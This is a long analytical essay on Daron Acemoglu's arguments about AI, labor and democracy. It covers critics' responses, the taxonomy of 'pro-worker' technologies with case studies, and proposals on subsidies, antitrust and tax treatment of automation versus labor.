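Suppose one company owns the only AI tool that lets nurses make certain diagnoses. The tool raises the value of a nurse's hour from $40 to $60, and the company charges $18 an hour for it, which leaves $2 for the nurse and the hospital to divide. The direction of the technology is good because nurses can do more with their skills. But the company takes 90 percent of the gain and can use the money to keep rivals out or influence health policy. If the company later finds it more profitable to replace nurses, they will have no other supplier to turn to.

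Employers decide how to use even a helpful tool. Schneier and Sanders imagine an AI assistant that could give a doctor more time with each patient. The practice's managers might instead assign that doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors.

The two cases explain why Acemoglu argues in *Harms of AI* that promoting competition may not be enough. In slides for an October 2021 talk, he refers more bluntly to the "futility of relying on competition" (Acemoglu, 2021). A rival to the nursing company would lower the $18 fee and leave more for nurses. But in the layoff model, more rivals would mean more layoffs, and in the market for personal data, a new platform would buy the same revealing data as the old one.

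"Futility" is still too strong if the aim is to limit political power, because breaking up a company leaves each successor with less money and fewer users to influence, even if all of them keep automating. The successors could lobby together where their interests agree, but each would be less able to act alone.

### Shared prosperity and democratic stability

Acemoglu's 2026 book, *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, explains why he thinks economic losses endanger political institutions. He says, as quoted in *Could AI Help Remake Liberal Democracy* (2026), that liberal democracy became popular because it delivered shared prosperity, a real voice in public affairs and good public services. People supported elections and rights partly because their lives were improving under them.

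In his account, this arrangement broke down as manufacturing declined. Automation and offshoring hurt workers without a degree, while college graduates grew in number and power. These graduates came to dominate the center-left, which said little about inequality and tried to change other people's culture and values. According to MIT's *Retooling to help democracy revive*, Acemoglu thinks a stranded working class then became alienated from the institutions that support democracy. Angelo (2026) reports in *The Nobel laureate who cowrote ‘Why Nations Fail’ warns U.S. democracy won’t survive* that he regards Donald Trump as a symptom of this long decline.

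Cowen disputes the economic part. He quoted Acemoglu's claim in the book that automation "severs the link between mass production and shared prosperity", and replied that automation had created the link. By his figures, labor's share of American income has fallen only from 62 to 60 percent, counting pay in company shares. He also cited a study of France up to 2019, by Barany, Patel and Siegel, which found no harm to the labor share. Acemoglu answered that the evidence for individual firms and industries is very clear, while changes in the mix of firms complicate the national figures. His answer defends his theory of automation, but the whole economy affects voters, and if other industries had made up most of the loss, automation would explain less of their discontent.

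Acemoglu's account also has several causes that are hard to separate. If people turned against liberal democracy mainly because educated elites looked down on them, higher wages alone might not win them back. His proposed "working-class liberalism" partly allows for this, since it would combine shared prosperity with more freedom for communities to keep their own values.

He made his strongest claim about AI and democracy to Lichtenberg in August 2026. He did not think a liberal democracy could survive if 50 to 70 percent of people became jobless and felt dispensable, with "no dignity at work", though he saw little sign of such losses at the time. His wording implies that replacing lost incomes would not be enough, because people would still feel unneeded.

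No modern democracy has had joblessness on that scale, so there is no direct evidence for the claim. His related remark about unemployed graduates, that "wherever that has happened in the past, you've had revolutions", goes too far. In 2013 more than half of young people in the labor force in Greece and Spain were unemployed, and both countries remained democracies. Families and welfare states supported many of the unemployed, and most older workers still had jobs and paid taxes. Those supports would be much weaker if most adults were out of work.

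### The Economist's attack

On August 17, 2026, six days after the book came out, The Economist published an article headlined "The world's most influential economist is oddly unconvincing". According to Ozturk, the article praised Acemoglu's productivity and generosity toward younger scholars, then questioned whether he deserved his reputation.

The best-documented charge concerns a 2001 paper by Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson. They argued that colonial powers set up institutions to extract wealth where European settlers died in large numbers, and that where settlers survived, the settlers demanded property rights for themselves. The three economists therefore used settler deaths to estimate how institutions affect income today. Many countries had no records, so the economists borrowed figures from neighboring countries or used deaths among soldiers and bishops. The economist David Albouy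 argued in 2012 that the result depends on these choices. The three replied that he had dropped much of Latin America and Africa from the sample. According to the blog post *I can't help it, the road just rolls out behind me*, a survey by the Institute for Replication found that economists overwhelmingly accept the paper's theory but not its empirical work.

The argument about AI doesn't use the settler data, so the magazine's other academic charge, that the theory of institutions is circular, is more relevant. It cited Cowen's complaint that in *Why Nations Fail*, the 2012 book by Acemoglu and Robinson, institutional change seems to come only from earlier institutional change. The feedback loop has a similar weakness. It can explain why powerful people stay powerful, but not why they sometimes lose, as American employers did when the New Deal strengthened unions. The magazine quoted Acemoglu's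 answer that one must study the particular institutions and events that came before. This is a reasonable way to do history, but it means the loop alone can't be used to predict when power will stop concentrating.

The Economist called Acemoglu too gloomy about AI and described his support for AI that helps workers as attractive but self-evident. It also asked who "we" refers to in the claim that we should steer the technology. Ozturk considers this a fair question, since industries can capture regulators, unions don't represent everyone, and expert committees may be accountable to nobody. He replies that leaving AI to the market doesn't avoid the problem, because executives and investors then steer it. This is a good reply to people who think the market is neutral, but it doesn't show that a government would steer better.

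Some of Acemoglu's defenders see the article as an example of elite influence. A Project Syndicate essay, reprinted by Dhaka Courier, calls it an ideological attempt to weaken a leading opponent of the industry's plans. Ozturk notes that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has sat on the board of The Economist Group since 2019, and that Anthropic's Claude supported the launch of the group's video product in 2025. Ozturk says no public evidence shows that a company ordered the article, and the Project Syndicate essay doesn't claim that one did.

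These connections are relevant, but they don't answer the criticisms. A theory of elite persuasion also becomes impossible to test if its supporters treat every critic as a product of such persuasion. And Acemoglu has plenty of prestige himself. On August 21, The Economist published his reply and Nature published his article on AI policy. The Economist also had him on the program for its October antitrust conference.

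Noah Smith, one of the critics The Economist quoted, thinks the magazine's criticisms are mostly justified but don't discredit Acemoglu, because the work of most top economists has similar faults. Smith adds that a 2026 paper Acemoglu wrote with Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott contradicts Acemoglu's warnings that automation pushes wages down. In the paper, they link low birth rates to faster wage growth and argue that firms respond to a shortage of young workers with labor-saving technology.

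The contradiction is smaller than it looks. Acemoglu told Cowen that automation helps when it responds to a shortage of workers, much as he and Restrepo had suggested about Germany, Japan and South Korea. If he is right, automation is less of a threat to aging countries, and their workers may keep more bargaining power than the feedback loop implies.

### Criticism from the left

Socialist reviewers like the economists' emphasis on power but find the analysis incomplete. Gerard Di Trolio, in Jacobin's *The Call for Working-Class Liberalism Is Coming From Inside the House* (2026), wants a fuller account of class, war and worker organization. He agrees that institutions matter and asks how people make them, whose power they protect and whether anyone can remake them. One Marxist answer comes from Nicos Poulantzas, who described the state as a "material condensation" of the balance between classes.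 In that view, the state is one of the places where workers and owners fight, so workers can't simply call on it to restrain the owners.

Di Trolio also thinks China is the greatest challenge to Acemoglu's framework, because the country now leads in several advanced technologies without the open politics that Acemoglu associates with innovation. Ozturk replies that Acemoglu never said authoritarian systems can't grow, only that they have trouble sustaining innovation and sharing its benefits. It is too early to tell whether China will have the same trouble.

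Acemoglu defines the working class very broadly. He told Cowen that it includes everyone who lives mainly from the labor market rather than from capital or their parents. He chose this definition because few people now work in industry and because he thinks social democracy relied too heavily on industrial unions. It covers both warehouse workers and the well-paid engineers who build the software that monitors them. A group this diverse could win elections, but it isn't obvious what it would demand from AI companies or who would organize it.

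Acemoglu is dismissive of Marxist alternatives. He calls "capitalism" a useless word because it covers economies as different as Sweden's and Egypt's, and he complains that parts of the left apply "oppressed/oppressor dynamics" to everything. He is right that countries with markets differ enormously, but the left-wing reviewers' point still holds, because in any of those countries someone has to organize workers before they can bargain over technology. Alberto Garzón defends Acemoglu in Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026) but still finds his proposals too vague.

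### Whether existing institutions will adapt

Other critics doubt that democracy needs to be remade. Cowen thinks educated elites mostly know best and should decide most policies, as long as everyone else feels included enough not to bring the system down. Acemoglu replied that this attitude caused the crisis. He wants governments to use expertise without creating a class of insular, overconfident experts who look down on other people.

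The Economist's editorial position also relies on gradual adaptation. According to the Project Syndicate essay, the magazine recommended a "measured approach" to AI in 2023, with room to add rules later. This makes sense if the harms appear slowly and governments can still respond. But if AI companies gain political influence in the meantime, later rules will be harder to pass.

Cowen's best historical example is the printing press. It spread the ideas of Marx and Lenin, with terrible results, yet free societies did not restrict it. Acemoglu agrees that people learned to live with print, though only after it contributed to the wars of religion. He concedes that education and social norms might adapt to social media algorithms within ten years. For now he would regulate the algorithms, because they can find and exploit each user's weaknesses in a way that a publisher can't.

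Schneier and Sanders think existing institutions are already failing, but most of their remedies are familiar, such as stronger antitrust enforcement and higher taxes on profits. Such reforms have worked before, though often slowly. British institutions adapted to the factory, but a weaver who lost his living in 1820 would have waited half a century for Parliament to recognize trade unions.

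## What counts as pro-worker AI

If institutions take decades to adapt, it would help to build technology that needs less correcting. In their February 2026 paper, Acemoglu and colleagues call for pro-worker technologies, which they define as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities." They apply this definition strictly enough to exclude many useful inventions, though they expect readers to find it innocuous.

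A technology must meet both halves of the definition to count as pro-worker. Suppose an engine maker adds software that lets only certified mechanics repair its engines. The certified mechanics' expertise becomes more valuable, but nobody can do anything new, so the software fails the full definition. It would pass the version in *Building pro-worker AI*, a two-page summary by Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, because that version omits the last four words.

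### Why expertise must be both needed and scarce

*Expertise*, a set of slides for an MIT course (Autor and Thompson, 2026), compares school crossing guards with air traffic controllers. Both protect lives by preventing collisions, but the median crossing guard earns $36,370 a year and the median controller $137,380.

The difference is mostly how many people can do the job. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in one to three days. An air traffic controller needs two to four years of college-level study and then thousands of hours of apprenticeship. A school short of guards could train parents or retirees, but an airport couldn't put crossing guards in its control tower. A scarce skill must also be in demand. Few people can still write shorthand, but hardly any employer will pay for it.

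A new technology can therefore reduce the value of expertise by making it unnecessary or common. It can increase that value by giving people a new use for what they know, or by creating work that few people can do yet.

### Five categories of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five categories. They expect all five to raise output per hour but to have different effects on expertise and the labor share. Most of their examples come from electrical work.

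| Category | Example | Value of expertise | Labor share | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Automating | Robot that installs cable | Down | Down | No |
| Expertise-leveling | Pulse oximeter | Up for newcomers, possibly down for incumbents | Up or down | Ambiguous |
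| New task-creating | Ethernet, fiber optics | Up | Up | Unambiguously |

Labor-augmenting technologies make workers more effective at tasks they already do. Suppose an electrician installs 10 meters of cable an hour at $5 a meter, earning $50. With an electric cable stripper, the electrician installs 12 meters an hour. If competition then lowers the price to $4.50 a meter, the electrician earns $54, but at $4 a meter, only $48. The outcome depends on how much more cable customers want when installation gets cheaper. Capital-augmenting technologies improve the machines, and the same arithmetic applies. Neither kind moves tasks between people and machines, so the labor share hardly changes.

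Automating technologies move tasks to machines, which lowers the labor share. How much expertise they devalue depends on the task. If anyone could learn to install cable in a few hours, a robot that did it would make little expertise obsolete. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them time, but went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, because it threatened to devalue their ability to craft stories, which is what studios pay them for. Acemoglu and colleagues credit the screenwriter example to the economist Anna Salomons.

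Expertise-leveling technologies let people do work that used to require someone with more training. A medical technician with a pulse oximeter, a small device that measures blood oxygen, can get a reading in moments. Previously, one person had to draw blood, another had to analyze it, and a doctor or nurse had to interpret the result. The technician's work becomes more valuable, but the others may lose income unless they can spend the time saved on harder cases.

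Acemoglu and colleagues call only new task-creating technologies unambiguously pro-worker, meaning that these technologies create only winners. People take on more of the economy's tasks, so the labor share rises. The new work requires expertise that few people have yet, so it tends to pay well, and nobody loses out because nobody was doing it before. For example, official statistics did not recognize data scientist as an occupation until 2018, and by 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists, with median earnings of $113,000.

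A new job title doesn't guarantee any of this. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehousing and delivery. Acemoglu and colleagues consider this closer to "more work" than to "new work", since people could learn the jobs quickly, and the pay was correspondingly low.

"Only winners" is also too strong. A new task has no workers already doing it, but the product it belongs to may have competitors. Cars created the occupation of auto mechanic, one of the paper's examples, and put carriage makers out of business. New tasks also don't necessarily go to the people who need them. Acemoglu and colleagues report that after 1980 automation mostly displaced production and clerical workers, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and often required far more education.

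### Three tools for aircraft mechanics

The economists imagine three AI products for aircraft maintenance to show that one goal can lead to very different tools. The United States had 161,000 aircraft mechanics and technicians in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. They need vocational training, and they must pass federal exams or work under a certified mechanic.

The Aviation Maintenance Automator is meant for "any kid with a screwdriver". The software monitors the job through cameras, microphones and thermal sensors on the worker's hard hat, and gives step-by-step instructions. Trained mechanics lose because airlines no longer need to pay extra for their training. Their pay would fall even if airlines hired more people. Airlines and passengers gain from lower costs, and pilots and cabin crew gain because planes spend less time on the ground. Untrained people also gain if their other options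 were worse-paid jobs.

The AMT Assistant is software for trained aircraft mechanics. The mechanic uploads photographs, notes and diagnostic data, and the software suggests tests and repairs, completes the paperwork and generates practice cases. Airlines and their customers gain, but junior mechanics gain most, since they can do work that airlines used to reserve for senior colleagues. Senior mechanics can take on rarer and more complex faults, but they face new competition from juniors. Acemoglu and colleagues say the concern about competition "is not frivolous" and describe the tool only as "much closer to pro-worker AI".

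AMT Liftoff is an AI tool that trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, first through simulated repairs and then with real-time support on the job. Mechanics who switch to this work benefit, as do space companies and their customers. Hardly anyone does the work yet, so no group of workers loses out. The economists call the tool unequivocally pro-worker but admit that such tools may be rare.

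The example makes the categories clear, but it assumes how each tool turns out. In the example, the AMT Assistant will always need a trained user, but an airline that had collected years of the tool's recommendations and the resulting repairs might be able to turn it into the Automator. The example also omits a possible harm from Liftoff. If enough mechanics leave for the space industry, airlines will have to pay more to keep the rest, which is good for mechanics but bad for passengers.

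### Patent examiners

Real products are harder to classify. Patent examiners have to search older patents and publications to find out whether an invention is new. Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office used to do this with keyword searches and could spend a full day going through thousands of documents for one application. The office began adding AI search in 2021. One tool, More Like This, takes a document the examiner considers relevant and finds others with similar ideas, even if they use different words. By June 2024, almost 80 percent of examiners had used at least one AI search feature.

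Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call the tool pro-worker. If examiners use the time they save to make deeper comparisons that weren't feasible before, the tool gives them new tasks and makes their judgment more valuable. If they only do the same work faster, it may just save labor. As with the AI assistant for doctors, the result depends on the employer. The office could keep its deadlines and expect more thorough work, or assign each examiner more applications.

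### Couriers who can't hear

In China, food couriers often have to phone customers to get into a gated apartment complex or find the right door. These calls are a serious obstacle for couriers who are deaf or hard of hearing. One of the country's two main delivery platforms introduced an AI calling system for them. The courier picks or types a message, such as a request for the door code, and the system phones the customer and reads it aloud in a natural voice.

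Chen, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Inclusive Work*, compared these couriers with hearing ones before and after the change. Two of the researchers explained in the Hoover Institution's *AI For Hearing-Impaired Workers* (2026) that the hearing-impaired couriers had earned 10 percent less per hour before it. They had also delivered more slowly and received over 30 percent more bad ratings, each of which brought a fine. The system closed about three-quarters of the gap in final-stage delivery speed, two-thirds of the gap in bad ratings and one-third of the gap in hourly pay. Couriers with the most severe hearing loss benefited most.

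These results may change, because an economics database listed the June 2026 version of Chen and colleagues' paper as temporarily unavailable pending an update. Acemoglu and colleagues date the tool to 2024 and say it closed the whole gap in customer reviews, but Chen and colleagues told the Hoover Institution that it arrived in mid-2022 and closed two-thirds of the gap in bad ratings.

The tool clearly helped these couriers, and Acemoglu and colleagues count it as pro-worker because it makes their skills more valuable. But it doesn't fit the only category they call unambiguously pro-worker, because phoning customers was not a new task. The tool let deaf couriers do something hearing couriers could already do, which fits the economists' definition of expertise-leveling. If the number of orders stays the same, each extra delivery by a deaf courier is one that another courier doesn't make.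 The loss to any one hearing courier is probably tiny, since the platform has millions of them. Still, the case suggests that the economists sometimes judge a tool by whom it helps rather than by their categories.

The platform also had its own reasons to build the system. Deaf and hard-of-hearing couriers worked longer hours and quit less often, so they were already more profitable than other couriers, and the system made them even more profitable. The rival platform soon introduced a system too. Hoffman thinks companies would have less incentive to help people with rarer disabilities.

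### The same software with a different purpose

Empowerment Companion is an AI assistant for cleaners, developed by a start-up and a social enterprise in the Pacific Northwest that employs people with disabilities. It reads work orders and tells each cleaner what to do next. For example, it might recommend a product for a grease stain and show a video of how to use it. It uses a camera to check whether the job meets the contract and sends the cleaner back if it doesn't.

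Acemoglu and colleagues call Empowerment Companion, a tool for cleaners, potentially pro-worker. They don't say the same of Flex, the app Amazon uses to monitor its delivery drivers, and they write that "the difference between these tools is intention rather than technology." In their view, the makers of Empowerment Companion want cleaners to become more independent and confident.

This answer creates a problem for the definition, because intentions are hard to verify and can change when a company gets a new owner or a tighter budget. The economists say they can't predict whether employers will decide it is more profitable to use Empowerment Companion like Flex. Empowerment Companion's step-by-step instructions and camera check also resemble the Aviation Maintenance Automator. They might help a cleaner with a disability get and keep a job without making cleaning expertise scarcer or better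 paid. Evidence about how employers use such tools, and what happens to pay and turnover, would be a better guide to whether the tools are pro-worker than statements of purpose.

### Whether scarce expertise is a proper aim

Soon after the paper came out, Gans attacked the concept itself, saying he doubts that anyone knows what pro-worker AI is. He does share some of its goals, as he would like technology to make incomes more equal and somewhat prefers technologies that increase labor's share of income.

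Gans begins with Autor's own view that expertise must be scarce to be valuable. A tool that expands what workers can do will usually make a capability more common, and so less valuable. Gans concludes that the definition is paradoxical because it requires technology to expand capabilities and raise their value at once.

The paradox can be resolved because pay depends on demand as well as supply. If a tool lets mechanics fix faults that nobody could fix before, airlines may want so many more mechanics that pay rises even as new people enter the trade. In MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI, explained*, Johnson describes pro-worker AI as "deploying AI in a way that increases the demand for human expertise." This wording avoids the difficulty better than the paper's does, because demand for expertise can increase without keeping anyone out of an occupation.

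Gans's comparison with education is harder to answer. When few people could read and write, those who could did very well. Universal schooling ended that advantage, and he doesn't recall anyone calling it bad for workers. Yet under the paper's categories, schooling is an expertise-leveling technology with ambiguous effects. Acemoglu and colleagues could reply that "ambiguous" is accurate, because mass literacy did hurt professional scribes, and that they never called leveling undesirable. But then "pro-worker" is a misleading name, because most people would hear it as a recommendation and expect it to clearly include teaching everyone to read.

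### Whether the concept protects incumbents

Gans also compares well-paid experts to a monopoly. An industry can earn more in total when one company controls it than when many compete, and workers as a group may likewise earn more if expertise stays limited to a few of them.

Suppose 100 specialists each earn $40 an hour. A new tool lets 50 more people, who earned $20 an hour elsewhere, do the same work. Customers buy all 150 hours only if the price drops to $30, so everyone in the occupation now earns $30 an hour. The original customers save $10 on each of 100 hours. On the extra 50 hours, customers gain an average of about $5 an hour, because they would have paid between $30 and $40.

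| Group | Change in each hour |
|---|---|
| 100 original specialists | −$1,000 |
| 50 newcomers | +$500 |
| Customers | +$1,250 |
| Total | +$750 |

Workers in the example lose a total of $500, but the economy gains $750, and most customers are workers too. If the price had dropped only to $35, the newcomers would have gained $750 and the specialists would have lost $500, so workers as a group would have gained $250. The same tool can help or hurt workers, depending on how much more of the service people want.

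The economists concede much of this in discussing Uber and Lyft. Survey figures in the paper's notes show that the United States had 289,000 taxi drivers and chauffeurs in 2000 and 780,000 in 2018. The main text gives an increase of only 60 percent, which doesn't match. Drivers' average earnings fell from 67 to 55 percent of the economy-wide average, though some of that drop may reflect part-time work, since the figures are for annual income. The economists grant that ride-hailing helped passengers and the new drivers, who greatly outnumber the old ones. They still don't call it pro-worker, because it made knowledge of city streets nearly worthless.

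That verdict gives a lot of weight to the incumbents. Elsewhere Acemoglu and colleagues side with the newcomers. They imagine an improved Liftoff II one day bringing competition for today's trainees, and say this worries them less because most people like free markets in theory but dislike competition in practice. They also want to loosen licensing rules that keep nurse practitioners from doing some of a doctor's work. So it is unfair to say that their policies aim to protect incumbents. The criticism is stronger when applied to their concept of pro-worker AI, which includes no rule for weighing one worker's loss against another's gain.

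*Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes the broader complaint that the economists reject four of the five categories. This is a misreading, since they rate three of the four as ambiguous and say that even automation is not "intrinsically undesirable". But ITIF is right that people benefit from automation as consumers and when they move to other work. In the government figures it cites, about 66 percent of people who had lost a job they'd held for at least three years were working again. That shows displacement is usually temporary, but not whether their old expertise still had any value.

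ITIF also points out that many jobs are dull or physically hard, and that the people who do them might be glad to see machines take over. The definition leaves this out. A machine that ended back-breaking work would count as bad for workers if the work had required scarce expertise, however much they disliked doing it.

### Whether anyone can identify it beforehand

Gans's remaining objection, which resembles Smith's argument about the inventor of 1870, is that a tool's effects on workers are hard to predict. His example is the paper's proposed assistant for teachers, which would analyze short quizzes and suggest how to group pupils. The economists write that it "might increase teacher efficacy" and that schools "might ultimately want to hire more teachers". Gans likes the idea but notices the hedging. The same tool might let more people teach well, which would make it expertise-leveling.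 The tool doesn't exist yet, so nobody can check what its effects would be.

*The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, adds historical cases. People expected cash machines to eliminate bank tellers, but the machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and moved tellers into customer service. Satellite navigation replaced map-reading and helped create ride-hailing and delivery apps. The navigation example supports both sides, since it also destroyed the value of what taxi drivers knew. AEI also argues that higher productivity will eventually raise wages, the "productivity bandwagon" claim that Acemoglu and Johnson dispute.

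The introduction to *Beyond Job Displacement*, an essay by Autor and Thompson (2026), similarly cautions that it is very difficult to know which occupations will thrive or struggle. The February paper acknowledges that most real technologies combine several categories. It also acknowledges that there are no data on how Schneider Electric's assistant for electricians affects wages, though the company's engineers reportedly finish maintenance reports in half the time.

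A buyer can see in advance whether a tool needs a trained user, whether it explains its advice, and whether the user can overrule it. These features would have distinguished the Automator from the AMT Assistant on the day they went on sale. They show whether a tool is meant to use expertise or do without it, but not how many people will enter the occupation or how far prices will fall. The definition is therefore more useful to someone designing or buying a tool than to an official who must certify that it will raise wages.

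### What happens to expertise in practice

An experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, shows how leveling works. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 customer-service agents who had been in the job for less than a year. For four weeks in early 2024, the company gave 2,895 of them, chosen at random, an AI assistant that suggested what each customer's problem was and how to solve it. Agents could send the suggestion, edit it or ignore it.

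The researchers divided agents into fifths according to their earlier customer ratings. When agents had access to the assistant, ratings in the bottom fifth rose by 0.81 points on a five-point scale, while ratings in the top fifth fell by 0.28 points. Customers of the top agents also came back slightly more often with the same problem. When using the assistant, these agents spent more time in other chats and answered more slowly, so it may have disrupted a routine that worked. So part of the leveling came from the best agents getting worse, rather than from others learning what they knew. But even these top agents were beginners, so the study doesn't show how the assistant would have affected veterans.

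Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, tested whether AI narrows the performance gap between people with different levels of schooling. They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a business problem and reply to an email from an imaginary boss, and gave a randomly chosen group an AI assistant. Without AI, the more educated participants scored 0.55 standard deviations higher. With it, everyone did better and the gap shrank to 0.14. When the AI users then answered questions without the assistant, the gap was 0.20. The less educated users kept a small part of their gain, but most of it depended on having the assistant.

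Neither experiment measured pay. If an employer can get good work from almost anyone who has the tool, people who were already good at the work may lose their advantage in wages as well as in scores. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) reports that AI made it easier for less skilled people to do the work, more of them competed for the same jobs, and skilled workers' extra pay shrank. The study compared wages over time and was not an experiment, but its findings fit the argument about scarcity well.

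AI could also make some expertise more valuable. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) distinguishes knowledge that people can write down from judgment they acquire through practice. By making written knowledge easy to get, AI would narrow the gaps between workers in that knowledge and might make schooling less valuable. Judgment would become more valuable if it and written knowledge work best together.

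Research on programmers shows how hard it is to predict which effect will be larger. Cruces and colleagues describe three field experiments with 4,867 software developers, in which an AI coding assistant increased completed tasks by 26 percent on average and helped less experienced developers most. They also describe a study of more than 160,000 developers in which mainly experienced developers gained and those early in their careers benefited little.

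## Policies meant to redirect AI

Only some of these policies require a government to judge which tools will help workers. Funding pro-worker AI does, for example, but lowering the tax on wages doesn't. In their February 2026 paper, Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine policies, most described in a paragraph or two. They don't say which market failure each policy would correct, and Gans dismisses the proposals as a "laundry list". The table pairs each proposal with the problem it best addresses.

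| Proposal | Problem it fits | How specific it is |
|---|---|---|
| Health care and education | Too few buyers for tools that support experts | Names the public payers and one payment rule |
| AI expertise in government | Officials can't judge what they buy | Suggests a federal advisory division |
| Research grants | Developers neglect collaboration between people and AI | Names a research topic but no budget |
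| Prize-like competitions | Public money can keep weak ideas alive | Names a model, the military agency DARPA |
| Tax reform | Taxes favor machines over hiring | Clear aim, with estimates in earlier work |
| Antitrust | Start-ups copy or sell to dominant firms | Stricter merger review and action on predatory pricing |
| Worker voice | Managers gain from weakening workers | Mostly a sketch |
| Protection against "expertise theft" | Companies use people's know-how without paying | A sketch |
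| Looser licensing | Incumbents block newly capable workers | Clear direction, no draft rules |

Government expertise and prizes would guard against bad decisions by governments rather than by markets. None of the nine policies deals directly with the ideal of AGI, which the economists count among the causes of the problem. They write that they "have little to say" about changing the ideology of a scientific field. According to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026), Acemoglu said at the launch that government could not steer AI alone and that industry researchers would have to change their priorities.

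The economists also recommend these policies more firmly in some places than in others. Acemoglu and colleagues call a formal role for workers "essential" in the two-page summary, but in the paper they write that it "could prove valuable".

### Public money

The proposals for health care and education are the most developed because governments already pay for much of both. In 2023, public insurance covered 43 percent of the $4.9 trillion Americans spent on health care, and public money covers about 92 percent of spending on schools. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest, for example, that Medicare and Medicaid could set payment rules for care that nurse practitioners provide with AI's help. Hospitals would then have a reason to buy AI tools for nurses.

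That plan depends on licensing reform, since a payment rule does little in a state that bars nurse practitioners from doing the work. The American Medical Association has for decades resisted giving them more of doctors' tasks. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research that generally finds licensing raises prices and has, at best, mixed effects on quality.

The MIT economists offer two precedents. After a 2009 law rewarded hospitals for adopting electronic health records and penalized those that didn't, the share of hospitals using them rose from about 10 percent to nearly all in less than a decade. Federal E-Rate subsidies helped connect schools to the internet, and by 2021, 95 percent of public school classrooms had WiFi. These cases are good evidence that public money can spread a technology quickly, but weaker evidence that it can make a technology good for workers. Inspectors can easily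 check whether a hospital has electronic records, but many doctors complain about the hours they spend typing into them.

The economists have a more modest aim for research grants, which is to find out why some combinations of people and AI make better decisions than either alone, while others make worse ones. Companies may neglect this work because competitors could copy the findings, which is a standard reason for public funding. The federal government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research from 2022 to 2024. Acemoglu and colleagues think that is enough to make a difference, though they acknowledge that frontier research has moved to companies, which hired almost 70 percent of new American AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004.

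The MIT economists would have developers compete for prizes to keep subsidies from protecting bad ideas. They point to China, where many subsidized firms compete fiercely and most eventually fail, and they doubt that American politics could tolerate so many failures. The solar company Solyndra gives some support to that doubt, since opponents of industrial policy still bring up its 2011 bankruptcy with a $535 million federal loan guarantee.

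### How the tax code treats workers and machines

Tax reform is the proposal with the most research behind it. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated effective tax rates, which reflect deductions as well as official rates. They put the rate on labor, mostly payroll and income tax, at 25.5 percent, or 33.5 percent counting the public benefits that people lose when they work. The effective rate on equipment and software was about 20 percent in 2000, 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax law.

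About half of the decline between 2000 and the 2010s came from faster deductions. A company that buys a machine normally deducts the price from its taxable income over several years. With full expensing, it deducts the whole price at once, which is worth more because the tax saving comes sooner. Congress allowed full expensing from 2018 to 2022 and then began to phase it out. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 restored it permanently. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) gives the following rates on new corporate investment, where a negative rate is a subsidy.

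| Investment | Before the 2025 law | After |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| Prepackaged software | 20.2% | 1.8% |
| Custom software | 13.3% | 1.8% |
| Research and development | −28.5% | −47.2% |

These rates come from a different model, so they don't continue the 2020 series exactly, but they show that Congress widened the gap the MIT economists wanted to close. The Congressional Research Service expects the law to have a small effect, raising business investment by about 1.4 percent.

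A calculation shows how such a gap can decide whether a firm automates. Suppose a worker would do a job for $40,000 a year after tax. A machine that does the same work costs $250,000, loses 13.9 percent of its value each year ($34,750), and must earn its investors 4 percent after tax ($10,000). With a tax rate *t*, the annual costs to the firm are

worker = 40,000 / (1 − *t*)

machine = 34,750 + 10,000 / (1 − *t*).

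| Tax rates | Worker | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| No taxes | $40,000 | $44,750 |
| Labor 25.5%, equipment 10% | $53,690 | $45,860 |
| Labor 25.5%, equipment 3.3% | $53,690 | $45,090 |
| Both 25.5% | $53,690 | $48,170 |

Without taxes, the worker is $4,750 cheaper than the machine, but at 2010s tax rates the machine is $7,830 cheaper. The firm therefore automates, even though the machine uses up more resources than the worker's time is worth.

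The last row shows a problem with the proposal to bring the two rates closer together. Even with equal rates, the machine stays cheaper, because the tax on capital applies only to the investors' return while the tax on labor applies to all of the worker's pay. With equipment taxed at 10 percent, the worker could compete only if the tax on labor fell below about 13 percent. Cutting taxes on wages would therefore help this worker much more than raising taxes on the machine.

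Using simulations in their 2020 paper, Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that the capital tax cuts between 2000 and the mid-2010s raised employment by 1 percent, at a cost of about $163,000 in revenue per job. A labor tax cut with the same overall cost would have raised employment by 3.6 percent, at about $46,000 per job.

They calculate that the best tax rates would be about 18 percent on labor and 27 percent on capital. Moving to these from the rates of the 2010s would raise employment by 4 percent but the labor share by only 0.8 percentage points. That is a small part of the 7 points the share had lost since 1980 in private businesses outside farming.

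### Disputes over taxing automation

These results depend on how much saving and investment would shrink if the government taxed capital more heavily. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that capital responds to taxes about as much as labor does. In the discussion printed with the paper, the economist Eric Zwick cited estimates for capital that are roughly ten times as high. Robert Hall thought that if capital were extremely responsive, the best tax on it would be around 10 percent, about the rate in the 2010s before the 2017 tax law. Acemoglu answered that the evidence doesn't support such an extreme response, but he agreed that the number is very uncertain.

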